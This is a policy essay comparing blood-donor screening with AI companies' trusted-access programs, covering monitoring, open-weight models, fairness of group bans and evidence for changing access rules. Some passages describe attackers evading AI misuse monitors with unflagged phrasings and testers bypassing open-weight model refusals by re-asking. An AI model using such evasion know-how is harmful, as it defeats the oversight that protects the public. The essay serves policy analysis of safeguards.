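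This argument depends heavily on how many queries the attacker needs. If ten answers are enough, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 40 percent. A reader commented under the essay that a model better than human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of answers. Anthropic says Fable 5 can already outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, so the comment looks more relevant now than when it was posted.

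The risk also rises with the number of attackers. If 200 attackers each need 100 answers, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one finishes undetected. The essay's solution is to react as cases appear. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to make biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

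The calculation also assumes that every query is a separate chance to catch the attacker. If the attacker finds a phrasing that the monitors never flag, the hundredth query is no more likely to be caught than the first. The essay proposes making this harder by using several different monitors, some of which see only part of the conversation, and by banning anyone who seems to be experimenting with ways past them. These measures are sensible, but an intelligent attacker can still adapt to them, a problem that HIV screening doesn't have. The closest equivalent is a donor on PrEP, whom blood services refuse because they can't rely on the test.

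Another advantage of blood tests is that a laboratory can discard a bad unit before it reaches a hospital. A classifier can likewise block an answer before the user sees it, but a reviewer who notices a pattern of misuse a week later cannot take back the answers the user already has.

A donor who passes the questionnaire still gets the same laboratory test as everyone else, whereas an AI user who passes the screening gets weaker filters. Mistakenly approving a dangerous user therefore also removes some of the protection that would have limited the damage, and monitoring has to make up for that loss.

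Blood services lose their second line of defence when they have no test for a new infection. Mosselmans and colleagues point out that donor selection is then the main barrier, as it was for AIDS in 1983. AI companies are in a similar position when their classifiers can't recognise a new toxin.

### Refused users and open-weight models

So far the example has assumed that a refused user goes without the capability, but they may download an open-weight model instead. H should therefore include only the additional harm that a malicious user can do with the restricted model, and b only the additional benefit to a legitimate user.

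Suppose an open-weight model gives refused attackers 80 percent of what they wanted and refused legitimate users 50 percent. Refusing an attacker then prevents only 20 percent of the harm, while refusing a legitimate user still loses 50 percent of the benefit, so the good screen beats open access only if H exceeds about 1,390b, instead of 556b. If both groups could replace the same share, the threshold would stay at 556b, but the company's choice would have less effect on both harm and benefit.

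Attackers may well find it easier than defenders to switch models. A hospital might need months to approve a new model, while a criminal needs nobody's permission and may prefer a model that no company monitors. But defenders can switch too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* mentions that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

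Technically skilled users can undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks that tested particular skills. The gap was larger in simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from the previous November. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

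Other estimates are similar. The US government testing centre CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities matched those of a closed model from February. But on a test of writing exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, so a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured the gap again in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3.

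It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a longer gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, which suggests that it is. But the research group Epoch AI, which compares general ability, estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*), and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) put it at four months the following May. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models on the public questions.

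Open-weight models can be dangerous even if they are less capable than the best closed models. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who can do what they want with GLM-5.3 don't need to deceive Anthropic or OpenAI to get access to a closed model. Screening is therefore most useful against people who need something only the strongest closed models can do.

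Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had limited its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners, who could use it only in controlled environments. By October the model was open-weight. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

Refusing an attacker access to a closed model may only delay the attack by several months. AISI regards that delay as time for defenders to prepare. In cybersecurity it can be valuable, because companies can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. A few months would help less against a new pathogen if developing and distributing a vaccine took longer.

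AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, and in more detail. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a user who was refused elsewhere and turned to GLM-5.2 might still not get much useful help.

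## Which approach treats people more fairly?

A ban on a group may prevent more harm than a weak screen, but it can shut out 20,000 harmless people in every 100,000 applicants. Comparing total benefit and harm doesn't show who those people are, or whether they could have avoided the refusal. Many people think it unfair to refuse someone because of what other members of a group do, but individual assessment avoids this less often than they expect.

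### Judging one person by others

The American lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men (MSM) excluded even a man who had been faithful to one man for twenty years. The blood service refused him because HIV was more common among other MSM, and nothing he did later could make him eligible.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, thought this kind of objection was weaker than it looks. His book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends decisions based on generalisations that are true of a group but not of every member. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* gives two examples. Pit bulls were about 1 percent of American dogs but caused 20 of the 28 recorded dog-bite deaths between 1983 and 1987, though most pit bulls are probably harmless. Some European football stadiums considered turning away all English spectators because a minority were violent.

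*A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter of the book, explains why Schauer doubted that individual evidence is very different from statistical evidence. Suppose a bus forces a woman's car off the road at night. She can't see whose bus it is, but 80 percent of the buses in town belong to the Blue Bus Company. She only has to show that the company is more likely than not to be responsible, yet most American courts would reject her claim because her only evidence is a statistic. They would let a jury hear the case if she thought she had read the company's name through fog, without her glasses, even if such sightings were right less than 80 percent of the time.

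So individual evidence isn't always more accurate, and it also depends on generalisations. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound is relying on past experience, in which most sounds like that came from buses.

Questions for blood donors also rely on generalisations. Most people who have recently had anal sex with a new partner don't have HIV, but a blood service turns them all away because infection is more common among them. Similarly, an AI company that asks for certificates relies on a belief about the people who hold them. On Schauer's view, both have replaced a broad generalisation with narrower ones. This is often an improvement, but only if the narrower traits predict the danger better than the broad one did.

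Schauer also pointed out that many decisions are all or nothing. A hockey referee who is 75 percent sure of a foul can't impose three quarters of the penalty. AI companies have more choice, because access tiers let an applicant they are unsure about use some capabilities but not the most dangerous ones, so a mistake does the applicant less harm.

### Thomson's case for individual evidence

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that there is a real difference between individual and statistical evidence. She imagined a taxi accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis. A witness's report that the taxi looked red is individual evidence, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening would also be individual evidence, because it could explain why one of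 them caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such causal connection to the accident. If a court relied on that share alone and reached the right answer, Thomson wrote, it would be "just luck".

Thomson didn't claim that individual evidence is always more reliable, and she accepted that we may need statistics to judge what causes what, so Schauer's examples don't refute her. But it is hard to say why a causal connection should matter more than a higher probability. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, a reply published alongside her article, Schmalbeck found her main argument unconvincing, though he was "far from sure" that it was wrong. Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* describes a later proposal, based on whether the court would have reached a different verdict if the facts had been different. This is known as sensitivity, but it is different from the sensitivity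 of a screen, which is the share of dangerous cases it catches.

These tests give awkward results for AI companies. A donor's answer about anal sex is the kind of evidence Thomson wanted, because it concerns a possible cause of infection. A testing certificate doesn't meet that standard, because an applicant would have it whether or not she planned a robbery. A company that refuses a freelancer for lacking a certificate is therefore using much the same kind of evidence as a group ban, even if somebody read her application carefully. A record showing that she had used an earlier account to attack a hospital would be different, because an honest person would be very unlikely to have one.

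Thomson was writing about courts, which hold people responsible for something that has already happened. Blood services and AI companies have to make predictions, and no evidence can guarantee what an applicant will do next. If they applied her standard strictly, they could refuse almost nobody. She also thought that people need to be surer when a mistake would do more harm. By that reasoning, a company can refuse an applicant who would be slightly inconvenienced on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse one whose business would close.

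*What it means to respect individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) offers a standard that is easier to apply to screening: the duty to learn more about a person grows with the effect of the decision on that person and shrinks with the burden of finding out. In one of the paper's examples, a deadly virus is spreading and a vaccine will make a few naturally immune people ill. Testing everyone first would take so long that many would die, so it may be fair to vaccinate without testing. The American government could give a similar excuse, at least for the first few days, for cutting off all foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026. The excuse is weaker for Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership because that rule has been in force for more than a year.

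### Is there a right to give blood?

In 2002 a Canadian named Kyle Freeman falsely denied having had sex with other men and gave blood that tested positive for syphilis. Canadian Blood Services sued him, and he argued that its ban on gay donors violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. An Ontario judge rejected this defence in 2010 and held him liable for the $10,000 cost of removing his blood from the system, according to JURIST's *Ontario court upholds ban on gay blood donors* (2010).

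*Court upholds right to refuse blood donations from gay men* (Maclean's) reports that the judge accepted that the ban had "significant ramifications" for the quality of gay men's lives. But she did not think this justified asking patients to accept less safety. She also found that no Canadian has a right to insist on donating, according to *Court permits ban on gay men donating blood* (Red Deer Advocate).

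The priority she gave to patients is hard to dispute, since they bear all the risk of infected blood. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2008)5 on donor responsibility and on limitation to donation of blood* (2008) also puts patients' right to protection above anyone's willingness to donate. But under the same clause, blood services should base their refusals on regularly updated data about infections. Patients' rights are a poor reason to keep a ban that adds almost nothing to safety.

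Fox, in *The Expressive Dimension of Donor Deferral*, agrees that giving blood is not a civic duty like voting or serving on a jury. He objects to the demeaning message the ban sends by treating even monogamous men who practise safe sex as if they probably had a disease. This objection applies whether or not people have a right to donate.

Canadian Blood Services eventually accepted much of the criticism of its donor policy. In 2016 Christopher Karas filed a human rights complaint that the policy discriminated against him, and the service settled it more than seven years later on confidential terms. In May 2024 the service apologised for the harm the policy had done, and it now acknowledges that the policy contributed to homophobia and HIV stigma.

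People who apply for AI access often have more to lose than blood donors do. A refused donor loses the chance to help, while a refused penetration tester may lose clients to a competitor who has access to the better model. This strengthens the tester's claim to a careful decision, though it doesn't give her a right to endanger a hospital's network.

### Neutral questions with unequal results

In May 2026, New Zealand replaced its three-month blood donation deferral for men who have sex with men with questions for all donors. Saxton, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy*, used a 2022 survey of these men to estimate the effect. They estimated that the change would raise the share eligible to donate from 13 to 41 percent among the 2,877 men with complete answers.

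That is a large improvement, but the new rule still excludes 59 percent of the men. The most common reason was anal sex with a casual partner, which applied to 51 percent, and recent PrEP use applied to 24 percent. In contrast, Whitaker, Huang and colleagues estimated in *Modeling US blood donor deferrals under a policy of individual risk assessment* that the American questions about partners and anal sex would exclude only about 1.2 percent of all blood donors.

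The two estimates aren't directly comparable. The New Zealand researchers recruited partly through gay dating apps and had to count casual partners over six months, while the rule covers three. The American estimate is for people who already give blood. Still, these differences probably don't explain most of the gap, and only about a quarter of the men in the ADVANCE study would have passed the new American questions. Neutral questions clearly exclude gay and bisexual men more often than other people.

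Whether this is unfair depends partly on the reason for it. *Improved access yet inequitable experience*, a Canadian study of gay and bisexual men's views, describes activists' complaint that heterosexuals who have casual partners and use condoms inconsistently can donate blood, while a man who has had anal sex once with a new partner cannot, even if he used a condom. In *The FDA’s new blood-screening policy includes more gays, but rejects more heterosexuals*, Ryan defends the continued exclusion of many gay men. He calculates that 6,125 gay and bisexual American men catch HIV every three months, or about 1 in 620 of those who don't already have it.

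Ryan's figure is a good reason to ask about anal sex, because those are the men whose infections a test is most likely to miss. It also shows how imprecise the questions are. If American men answered as the New Zealanders did, a blood service would turn away more than 350 men for every newly infected one. More detailed questions would be fairer to the rest of these men, but Britain and Canada found that donors answered such questions less reliably.

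Excluding PrEP users from donating blood is harder on people who have been careful. In Dorfman's experiment, participants were more reluctant to receive blood from gay men on PrEP than from gay men who didn't take it, even after learning how well the drug works. He fears that the exclusion reinforces this stigma. He suggests that blood services freeze plasma, the liquid part of blood, for four months and release it if the donor tests negative again. This would replace a rule about PrEP users with a check on each donor, but it wouldn't help with red cells, which blood services normally can't store for that long.

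Despite these inequalities, the people affected seem to prefer the questions. In the New Zealand survey, 86 percent chose detailed personal questions over a blanket deferral, although they were told that the questions might let them donate sooner. British data suggest that more gay and bisexual men now give blood. AABB's *UK Survey Finds Increase in Gay and Bisexual Male Blood Donors* (2026) reports that 7.5 percent of male donors in a recent survey identified as LGBTQ+, up from 1.8 percent in 2014, though the two surveys used somewhat different methods.

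### Nationality and ownership

Categorical restrictions can exclude people because of their nationality, which most can't easily change, or because of who owns their employer, which employees can't change. In June 2026, an order cut off Canadian developers at the software company Legion from Fable 5, although nobody had accused them of anything. Better evidence about their work would not have helped, because the order made no allowance for it.

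Anthropic has a stronger argument for its ownership rule, which is that Chinese law can force a company to cooperate with intelligence services. Such a law resembles Thomson's drunken party because it could help cause the harm. A Canadian passport has no similar connection to the misuse of an AI model. The argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's other aim of limiting Chinese competition.

Ross also worries that relying on demographic statistics may add to a pattern of oppression or expose one group to more mistakes than others. A Chinese researcher is likely to meet the same obstacle repeatedly, because both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude customers in China. If the companies made mistakes at random, someone wrongly refused by one could often get access from the other.

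Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024 that even American allies might object if Washington could make a cloud company cut off their AI developers without clearly explaining how it decided. In 2026, the US government removed SK Telecom from Anthropic's program because it suspected SK Telecom of having ties to China, which the company denied.

### Applicants without an employer or money

Suppose two penetration testers are equally skilled and honest, but one works for a bank in London and the other freelances in Nairobi. The bank can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. The freelancer can get only Defense Access, the lowest tier, and needs a paid plan and a physical photo ID.

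She could start a firm, but without accreditation or similar proof, it would have to be a year old and employ a second certified tester. Certificates and subscriptions are also likely to take a larger share of her income than of a London salary. Each requirement has a plausible purpose, but none shows whether she is honest.

Anthropic's exclusion of independent researchers from its Red Team tier is especially hard to defend as an individual assessment. A testing firm can meet the tier's evidence requirement with a single recent credit for finding a software flaw, as long as the credit is in the firm's name, but an independent researcher with fifty such credits can't apply. Anthropic may reasonably want the safeguards a firm provides, such as company-controlled devices, but then it is judging the applicant's employer more than the applicant.

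Liu and Liang describe a basketball player who does very well in a reliable tryout but comes from a school that usually sends weak players. They think the coaches should give priority to the tryout. The researcher's fifty credits are similar to the tryout, though they are evidence of skill rather than of good intentions.

OpenAI's biology program doesn't accept individuals at all, so Carter and Butchello's worry about favouring scientists at wealthy institutions applies there too.

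The evidence on how much this matters in practice is only anecdotal. Helton and van de Meer both got into Anthropic's program as individuals, but van de Meer had more than twenty years of blog posts to show. Some individual researchers lost their access at OpenAI because of a technical fault and had to apply again. Neither company publishes its refusals by country or type of employment, so outsiders can't tell whether honest applicants from poorer countries are refused more often. Researchers could estimate this roughly by copying the New Zealand study, surveying freelance testers in several countries and counting how many meet the published requirements.

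### The cost in privacy

People accepted through individual assessment also give up more privacy. Donors have to discuss their sex lives with a stranger or a computer. AI applicants submit identity documents and descriptions of their work, and most then let the company keep records of what they do. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters.

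Almost everyone who gives up private data for access is harmless. If 10 of 100,000 applicants are malicious, the company collects private data from 99,990 honest people to find them. The burden is also uneven, because some organisations have an exemption that lets them use Anthropic's program without data retention, while a freelancer is unlikely to have negotiated one. Applicants outside the United States also have their records sent to an American company. Allison and Triolo mention French experts who warned their president that American identity checks for cloud computing could expose personal data and trade secrets.

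A company can't easily make its decisions both fairer and more private. Passports and certificates reveal relatively little about a person, but they are weak evidence of what she intends. Monitoring her conversations with the model gives the company much better evidence, because a thief's conversations may differ from a tester's, but it intrudes more on her privacy.

### Reasons, appeals and private companies

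A donor who fails the questionnaire can usually work out which answer was responsible and when to come back, but someone refused access to an AI capability may not be able to. Anthropic promises to email a decision but does not promise reasons or offer an appeal. A refused applicant can reapply, but may have to guess which part of the evidence was weak. OpenAI's support staff can't explain or overturn a refusal.

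Anthropic can withdraw access for policy violations at its "sole discretion". A tester who loses access mid-contract may have no one to appeal to except the company that removed her.

Many people object to private companies deciding what counts as legitimate research. The virologists Anthropic banned had evaded its regional block, but even when a scientist applies openly, access may depend on whether an employee at an AI company thinks a virus is worth studying.

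The Freeman case shows that constitutional rights may not help much here. The judge held that the Charter didn't apply to Canadian Blood Services because it was not part of the government. But the service still needed Health Canada's approval to change its donor rules, and Karas could take his complaint to a human rights body. AI companies, by contrast, generally set their own entry requirements. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government, but this adds a check on the applicant, not on Anthropic.

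A company can reasonably reply that formal hearings would be too slow. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, and a hospital dealing with an attack may not be able to wait longer. A company may also face lawsuits and public blame if it approves someone who causes a disaster, so it has good reason to want the final decision. That risk also gives it a reason to refuse too many people, since it loses only a small customer when it wrongly refuses a freelancer.

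The best argument against giving detailed reasons for a rejection is that dishonest applicants would learn from them. An applicant who is told that her fake client reference looked invented may invent a more convincing one. This is a good reason to keep some monitoring signals secret, but Anthropic already publishes a list of the evidence it accepts, so telling an honest firm that its registration document was out of date would reveal very little.

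An outside reviewer could see the secret reasons for a refusal without revealing them to the applicant. The reviewer might hear only contested refusals, so that most decisions stayed quick. They could also check a sample of the other refusals for signs that the company refuses some kinds of applicants too often. Feldman and colleagues' scheme for biology includes a human review before any suspension but doesn't specify how appeals would work.

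It is less clear who should review applicants. A government agency could look at intelligence that a company never sees, but after June 2026 foreign applicants have reason to doubt that an American agency would treat them fairly. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers of large AI models could report to their own governments, which would share some of the information under agreed rules. A similar arrangement could let the freelancer in Nairobi prove her identity and record to a Kenyan authority instead of a company in California. It would do little for a scientist whose government is hiding a weapons program, because the AI company would have no good reason to trust that government's word.

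## How should access rules change as evidence comes in?

An outside reviewer can correct one unfair refusal, but if the rule is too strict or too loose, somebody has to change it for everyone. Blood authorities have mostly done this in small steps. They count infections among donors, relax a rule slightly, compare the counts before and after, and use the result to decide the next change. AI companies widened access several times in 2026 with much less published evidence about misuse, and their models kept changing.

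### How blood services learn from a rule change

The comparison requires data from before the change. According to AABB, the FDA, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, and the large US blood collectors have run a shared monitoring system since 2015. That year, the FDA changed its rule for men who have sex with men from a lifetime ban on donating blood to a 12-month deferral.

Researchers then compared first-time donors under the two rules, using 4.8 million donations. ContagionLive's *First-Time Blood Donors* gives an estimated 2.62 new HIV infections per 100,000 person-years under the ban and 2.85 under the deferral, a difference that could be due to chance. Saifee and colleagues report that the rate among first-time donors fell from 2.82 to 1.88 after the FDA shortened the deferral to three months. AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025) describes a broader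 comparison of more than 43 million donations from 2017 to 2023, which found that HIV incidence fell among donors as a whole. With so many donations, a large increase in risk would probably have been detected.

A small change is useful partly because it admits some of the people the old rule excluded, but it provides evidence only about those people. The 12-month rule admitted men who had not had sex with a man for a year. The FDA could not tell from their blood what would happen if blood centres accepted men with current partners, so it relied on British and Canadian experience and on its own pilot study, ADVANCE.

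In Britain, a joint unit of NHS Blood and Transplant and the UK Health Security Agency has collected national figures since 1995. When a repeat donor tests positive, staff may trace the patients who received earlier donations. The unit's *Safe Supplies 2024* describes 11 such investigations in England, which identified 22 patients. Staff could test only seven of them because the other 15 had died. They found no transmissions, though three investigations were still open. This is reassuring, but with so few patients tested, a transmission could easily have been missed.

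### Results since individual assessment began

The first American results came from Vitalant, a large blood collector that compared the years before and after it introduced the new questions. AABB's *No Increase in Transfusion-Transmitted HIV or Hepatitis B Following Implementation of IDA* (2024) reports that neither infection became more common in donations. About 2 percent of both men and women reported a new partner or more than one, but Vitalant deferred only 0.10 percent of the men and 0.08 percent of the women for anal sex with such partners.

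A later, larger comparison by four blood collectors, including Vitalant, covered 18,154,161 donations, about half from the 15 months before the change and half from the 15 months after. According to AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025), the prevalence of HIV and hepatitis B stayed stable. Syphilis rose from 35 to 45 cases per 100,000 donations, but it was rising in the general population too. HIV became slightly more common in some groups, including Hispanic donors and those aged 25 to 54, and the researchers want to keep monitoring this.

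Prevalence includes donors who caught HIV years ago, whom the tests reliably detect. The researchers did not yet have figures for new infections, which matter more for patients' safety. The data from nine million donations under the new questions make a large increase in HIV-positive donors unlikely, but they can't rule out a small increase in the number of people who give blood during the window period.

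Britain has used individual questions for longer. JPAC's counts imply that four repeat donors caught HIV in 2019–2021, mostly under the old rule, and nine in 2022–2024, under the new one. The increase could be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five if the true rate had not changed.

Six of the nine cases came in 2024. According to the NHSBT/UKHSA Epidemiology Unit, these donors were three men and three women, and two of the men reported sex with men. One was ineligible and had failed to disclose anal sex and recent partners of both sexes. The other was eligible, though his partner was taking PrEP. The remaining four donors reported heterosexual sex, so the old rule would probably have accepted them too.

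*Safe Supplies 2025* (2026), from the NHSBT/UKHSA Epidemiology Unit, reports that only one British repeat donor showed signs of recent infection with HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C in 2025, and concludes that the 2021 change has not affected blood safety. Investigators also looked into 110 suspected transmissions that year and have confirmed none, although two cases are still open, according to *Transfusion-Transmitted Infections (TTI)* (2026) from SHOT, Britain's scheme for reporting transfusion accidents. This second result is limited evidence about the donor questions, because 100 of the 110 reports concerned bacteria, which have little to do with a donor's sex life.

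Canadian Blood Services found HIV in seven blood donations and one plasma donation between September 2022, when it began asking its questions, and the end of 2024. O'Brien describes the rate as similar to before but wants a longer period of observation. With about three cases a year, even a doubling would be hard to recognise. If there were nine cases in the three years before a change and 18 in the three years after, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

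Canada's anonymous surveys also cast doubt on whether the comparison tests the screening questions. Before the change, 0.86 percent of donors said they had recently had anal sex with a new partner or with more than one partner. Afterwards, when the questions should have excluded all such donors, the figure was 0.76 percent. Apparently almost nine in ten people who should have been excluded gave blood anyway. The stable HIV rate is therefore reassuring about the safety of Canadian blood, but it is weak evidence that the questions keep it safe.

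### Why some rules outlasted the evidence

In 2011, Canadian Blood Services was already trying to end its lifetime ban on donations from men who have sex with men. Like the American ban, it went back to 1977, so it covered a longer period each year. "A lifetime ban extending by one year every year is just not sustainable," said Lorna Tessier of the service, quoted in HIV Plus (2011). The service funded research on lifting the ban, but Canada took another 11 years to start assessing donors individually.

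Some of this caution comes from memories of infected blood. In Britain, thousands of patients caught HIV or hepatitis C from transfusions and plasma products in the 1970s and 1980s. In May 2024, a public inquiry criticised the blood services for being slow to introduce tests and improve information for donors. They were slow partly because officials had waited for more information or a better test. Mosselmans and colleagues mention earlier inquiries in other countries, including France and Japan, that also blamed the authorities for inaction.

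Officials can learn from these reports that waiting for evidence before tightening a rule can be disastrous, but they can easily turn that sound lesson into a reason never to loosen one. When a patient is infected because a rule was loosened, there is a known victim, an investigation and perhaps a court case. But hardly anyone can trace a particular patient's death to the blood lost when a strict rule turned away thousands of safe donors. AI companies face a similar imbalance, since nobody hears about the flaw a refused researcher would have found.

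Keeping a rule too long can also do damage that outlasts the rule. From 1999 Canada turned away blood donors who had spent time in countries with "mad cow disease", because transfusions can transmit the human form. This was reasonable at first, since the human disease can take many years to appear. But a later assessment put the risk without the rule at less than 1 in 16 million, and Canada dropped it in stages in 2021 and 2023. By O'Brien's figures, only 7.8 percent of the roughly 66,000 people turned away under the rule came back in the year after the last stage. The rate was 15.1 percent for people refused since 2017 and 6.5 percent for those refused earlier. A developer who switches to an open-weight model after a refusal may be just as hard to win back.

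A ban also limits the evidence that could justify lifting it. A blood service that refuses all men who have sex with men can learn about their infections only from men who break the rule or from a separate study. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with models, but Mosselmans and colleagues found that only two of the 14 studies they reviewed used validated models. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't let independent researchers into its Red Team tier, so it can't see how they would behave there.

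### How AI access widened in 2026

OpenAI began its trusted access program for cybersecurity as a pilot in February 2026. On 16 April it named the first organisations taking part, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and committed $10 million in credits to help defenders use its models. It also gave the American and British government testing institutes a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI promised to keep expanding the program "as we learn", but the announcement contained no results from the first two months.

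Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in early April and added roughly 150 on 2 June. To support the expansion, Anthropic cited the more than 10,000 serious flaws that the first partners had found using Mythos Preview. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

These are good reasons to think the access was valuable. Each newcomer also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. But Anthropic did not say how well the first 50 had met them, or whether anyone had misused the model, even though reports of unauthorised users had emerged within days of its launch.

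Anthropic also relied on a forecast that many other companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. It thought they might release them without adequate safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare. It acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities.

On 6 October, after the government's 18-day restriction in June, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification program into three tiers and opened its Mythos models to many more applicants. Its partners' count of verified flaws had grown to at least 129,000, but that figure measured the benefit of access, not the risk. Blood services loosened their rules after checking that infections had stayed rare. Anthropic could have published a similar measure of risk, such as how many of its first 200 partners had lost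 control of an account.

### When a new model makes old evidence obsolete

Even a perfect record of AI misuse would soon go out of date. By contrast, a British count of HIV infections from 2019 still helps to judge Britain's blood donation rule in 2026, because doctors have understood the danger of HIV in donated blood since the 1980s and the tests have only improved.

AI models became much more dangerous while companies were widening access. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public in July, never took over the institute's hardest network. On 1 December, AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over that network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for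 GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the older model never beat the network, so the difference between the models is still large.

Suppose OpenAI had approved 5,000 testers for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no serious harm in five months. Perhaps none of them was malicious, or perhaps some were but the model didn't help them enough. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI couldn't tell which was correct. Astra might also attract attackers who had seen no point in applying before.

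Some evidence about people stays valid when a new model comes out. For example, a new release won't make reviewers any better at spotting forged client references. A company should therefore keep its figures about people separate from its figures about the model, and collect only the model figures again for every major release. OpenAI already does something similar when it keeps the ordinary filters on its newest models for lower-tier members.

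Restrictions on a model can also become obsolete once open-weight models catch up with it. If that takes 4 to 7 months, as AISI's estimate for cybersecurity suggests, a rule written for one model could become pointless for that model within a year, by which time it could also be too loose for the model's successor.

### What a program would have to publish

To justify loosening or tightening a rule, a company would need to publish at least these figures for each tier and model:

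| Figure | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Applications, approvals and refusals, by country and type of applicant | Who bears the cost of the rule |
| Share of a random sample of refused applicants who prove legitimate on a second review | False refusals |
| Share of test applications with invented credentials that get through | How well reviewers detect fakes |
| Confirmed misuse and stolen accounts per 1,000 approved users, and the time taken to notice | Harm after approval |
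| Tasks the model can do that open-weight models can't | How much a refusal prevents |
| Flaws that users fixed, as well as flaws they found | The benefit of access |

The last figure matters because an unpatched flaw can still let an attacker in, and Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

A report of no misuse means little without the number of users. If there are no cases among n users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 200 organisations, that is 1.5 percent. A company would need 3,000 users with no detected misuse to bring that upper limit down to 0.1 percent, or 6,000 if it detects only half of all misuse.

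British blood services publish figures on the donors they turn away. In 2022 they began testing donors for past exposure to hepatitis B, which can leave a hidden infection. In 2024 they turned away 1,875 people because of this test, and the NHSBT/UKHSA Epidemiology Unit reports that three of them had a hidden infection. Since testing began, 45 percent of the people refused have been of Asian or Black heritage, although about 90 percent of blood donors are white. People may disagree about whether the extra safety justifies these refusals, but the figures show roughly how many donors are refused and which groups are disproportionately affected.

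When a harm is very rare, tracking a more common warning sign can help. The British unit monitors syphilis partly because, like HIV, it spreads through sex, but it is easier to count. In 2024, syphilis appeared in 181 donors and HIV in 10. An AI company could similarly count the dangerous requests its filters block. But detected syphilis cases among British donors have risen partly because of a more sensitive test, and blocked requests might likewise rise only because the company changed its filter.

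### Expiry dates, pilots and triggers

An expiry date forces somebody to review the evidence. The American lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men had no expiry date and lasted 30 years. Health Canada required an assessment five years after it approved screening donors by their individual behaviour. Five years is reasonable for a familiar virus like HIV but much too long for AI. An AI access rule could expire after six months or when the company releases a stronger model, whichever comes first.

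The company also has to decide what happens if nobody finishes the review in time. Letting the restriction lapse could open a dangerous capability by accident, but renewing it automatically would make the deadline pointless. One solution is to let members of an excluded group apply for individual assessment once the exclusion expires, without giving them access by default. Approved users' access to the most dangerous capabilities could also end unless somebody renews it.

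A staged pilot would provide better evidence than most blood services have had. They usually changed a donor rule for everyone at once, so it was hard to tell whether a rise in syphilis among donors was caused by the new rule or reflected a rise in the wider population. An AI company controls each account separately, so it could take 400 independent researchers who meet every requirement for a higher tier except having an employer, admit a random half under close monitoring, and compare the two halves after six months.

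Such a pilot would produce the evidence that can't be collected under a ban. With only 200 people admitted, it would reveal common problems but probably miss rare ones. It would also be hard to defend for advanced work on pathogens, where one mistake could be irreversible. In that field, a company could start by testing its screening with invented applications, without giving anyone access.

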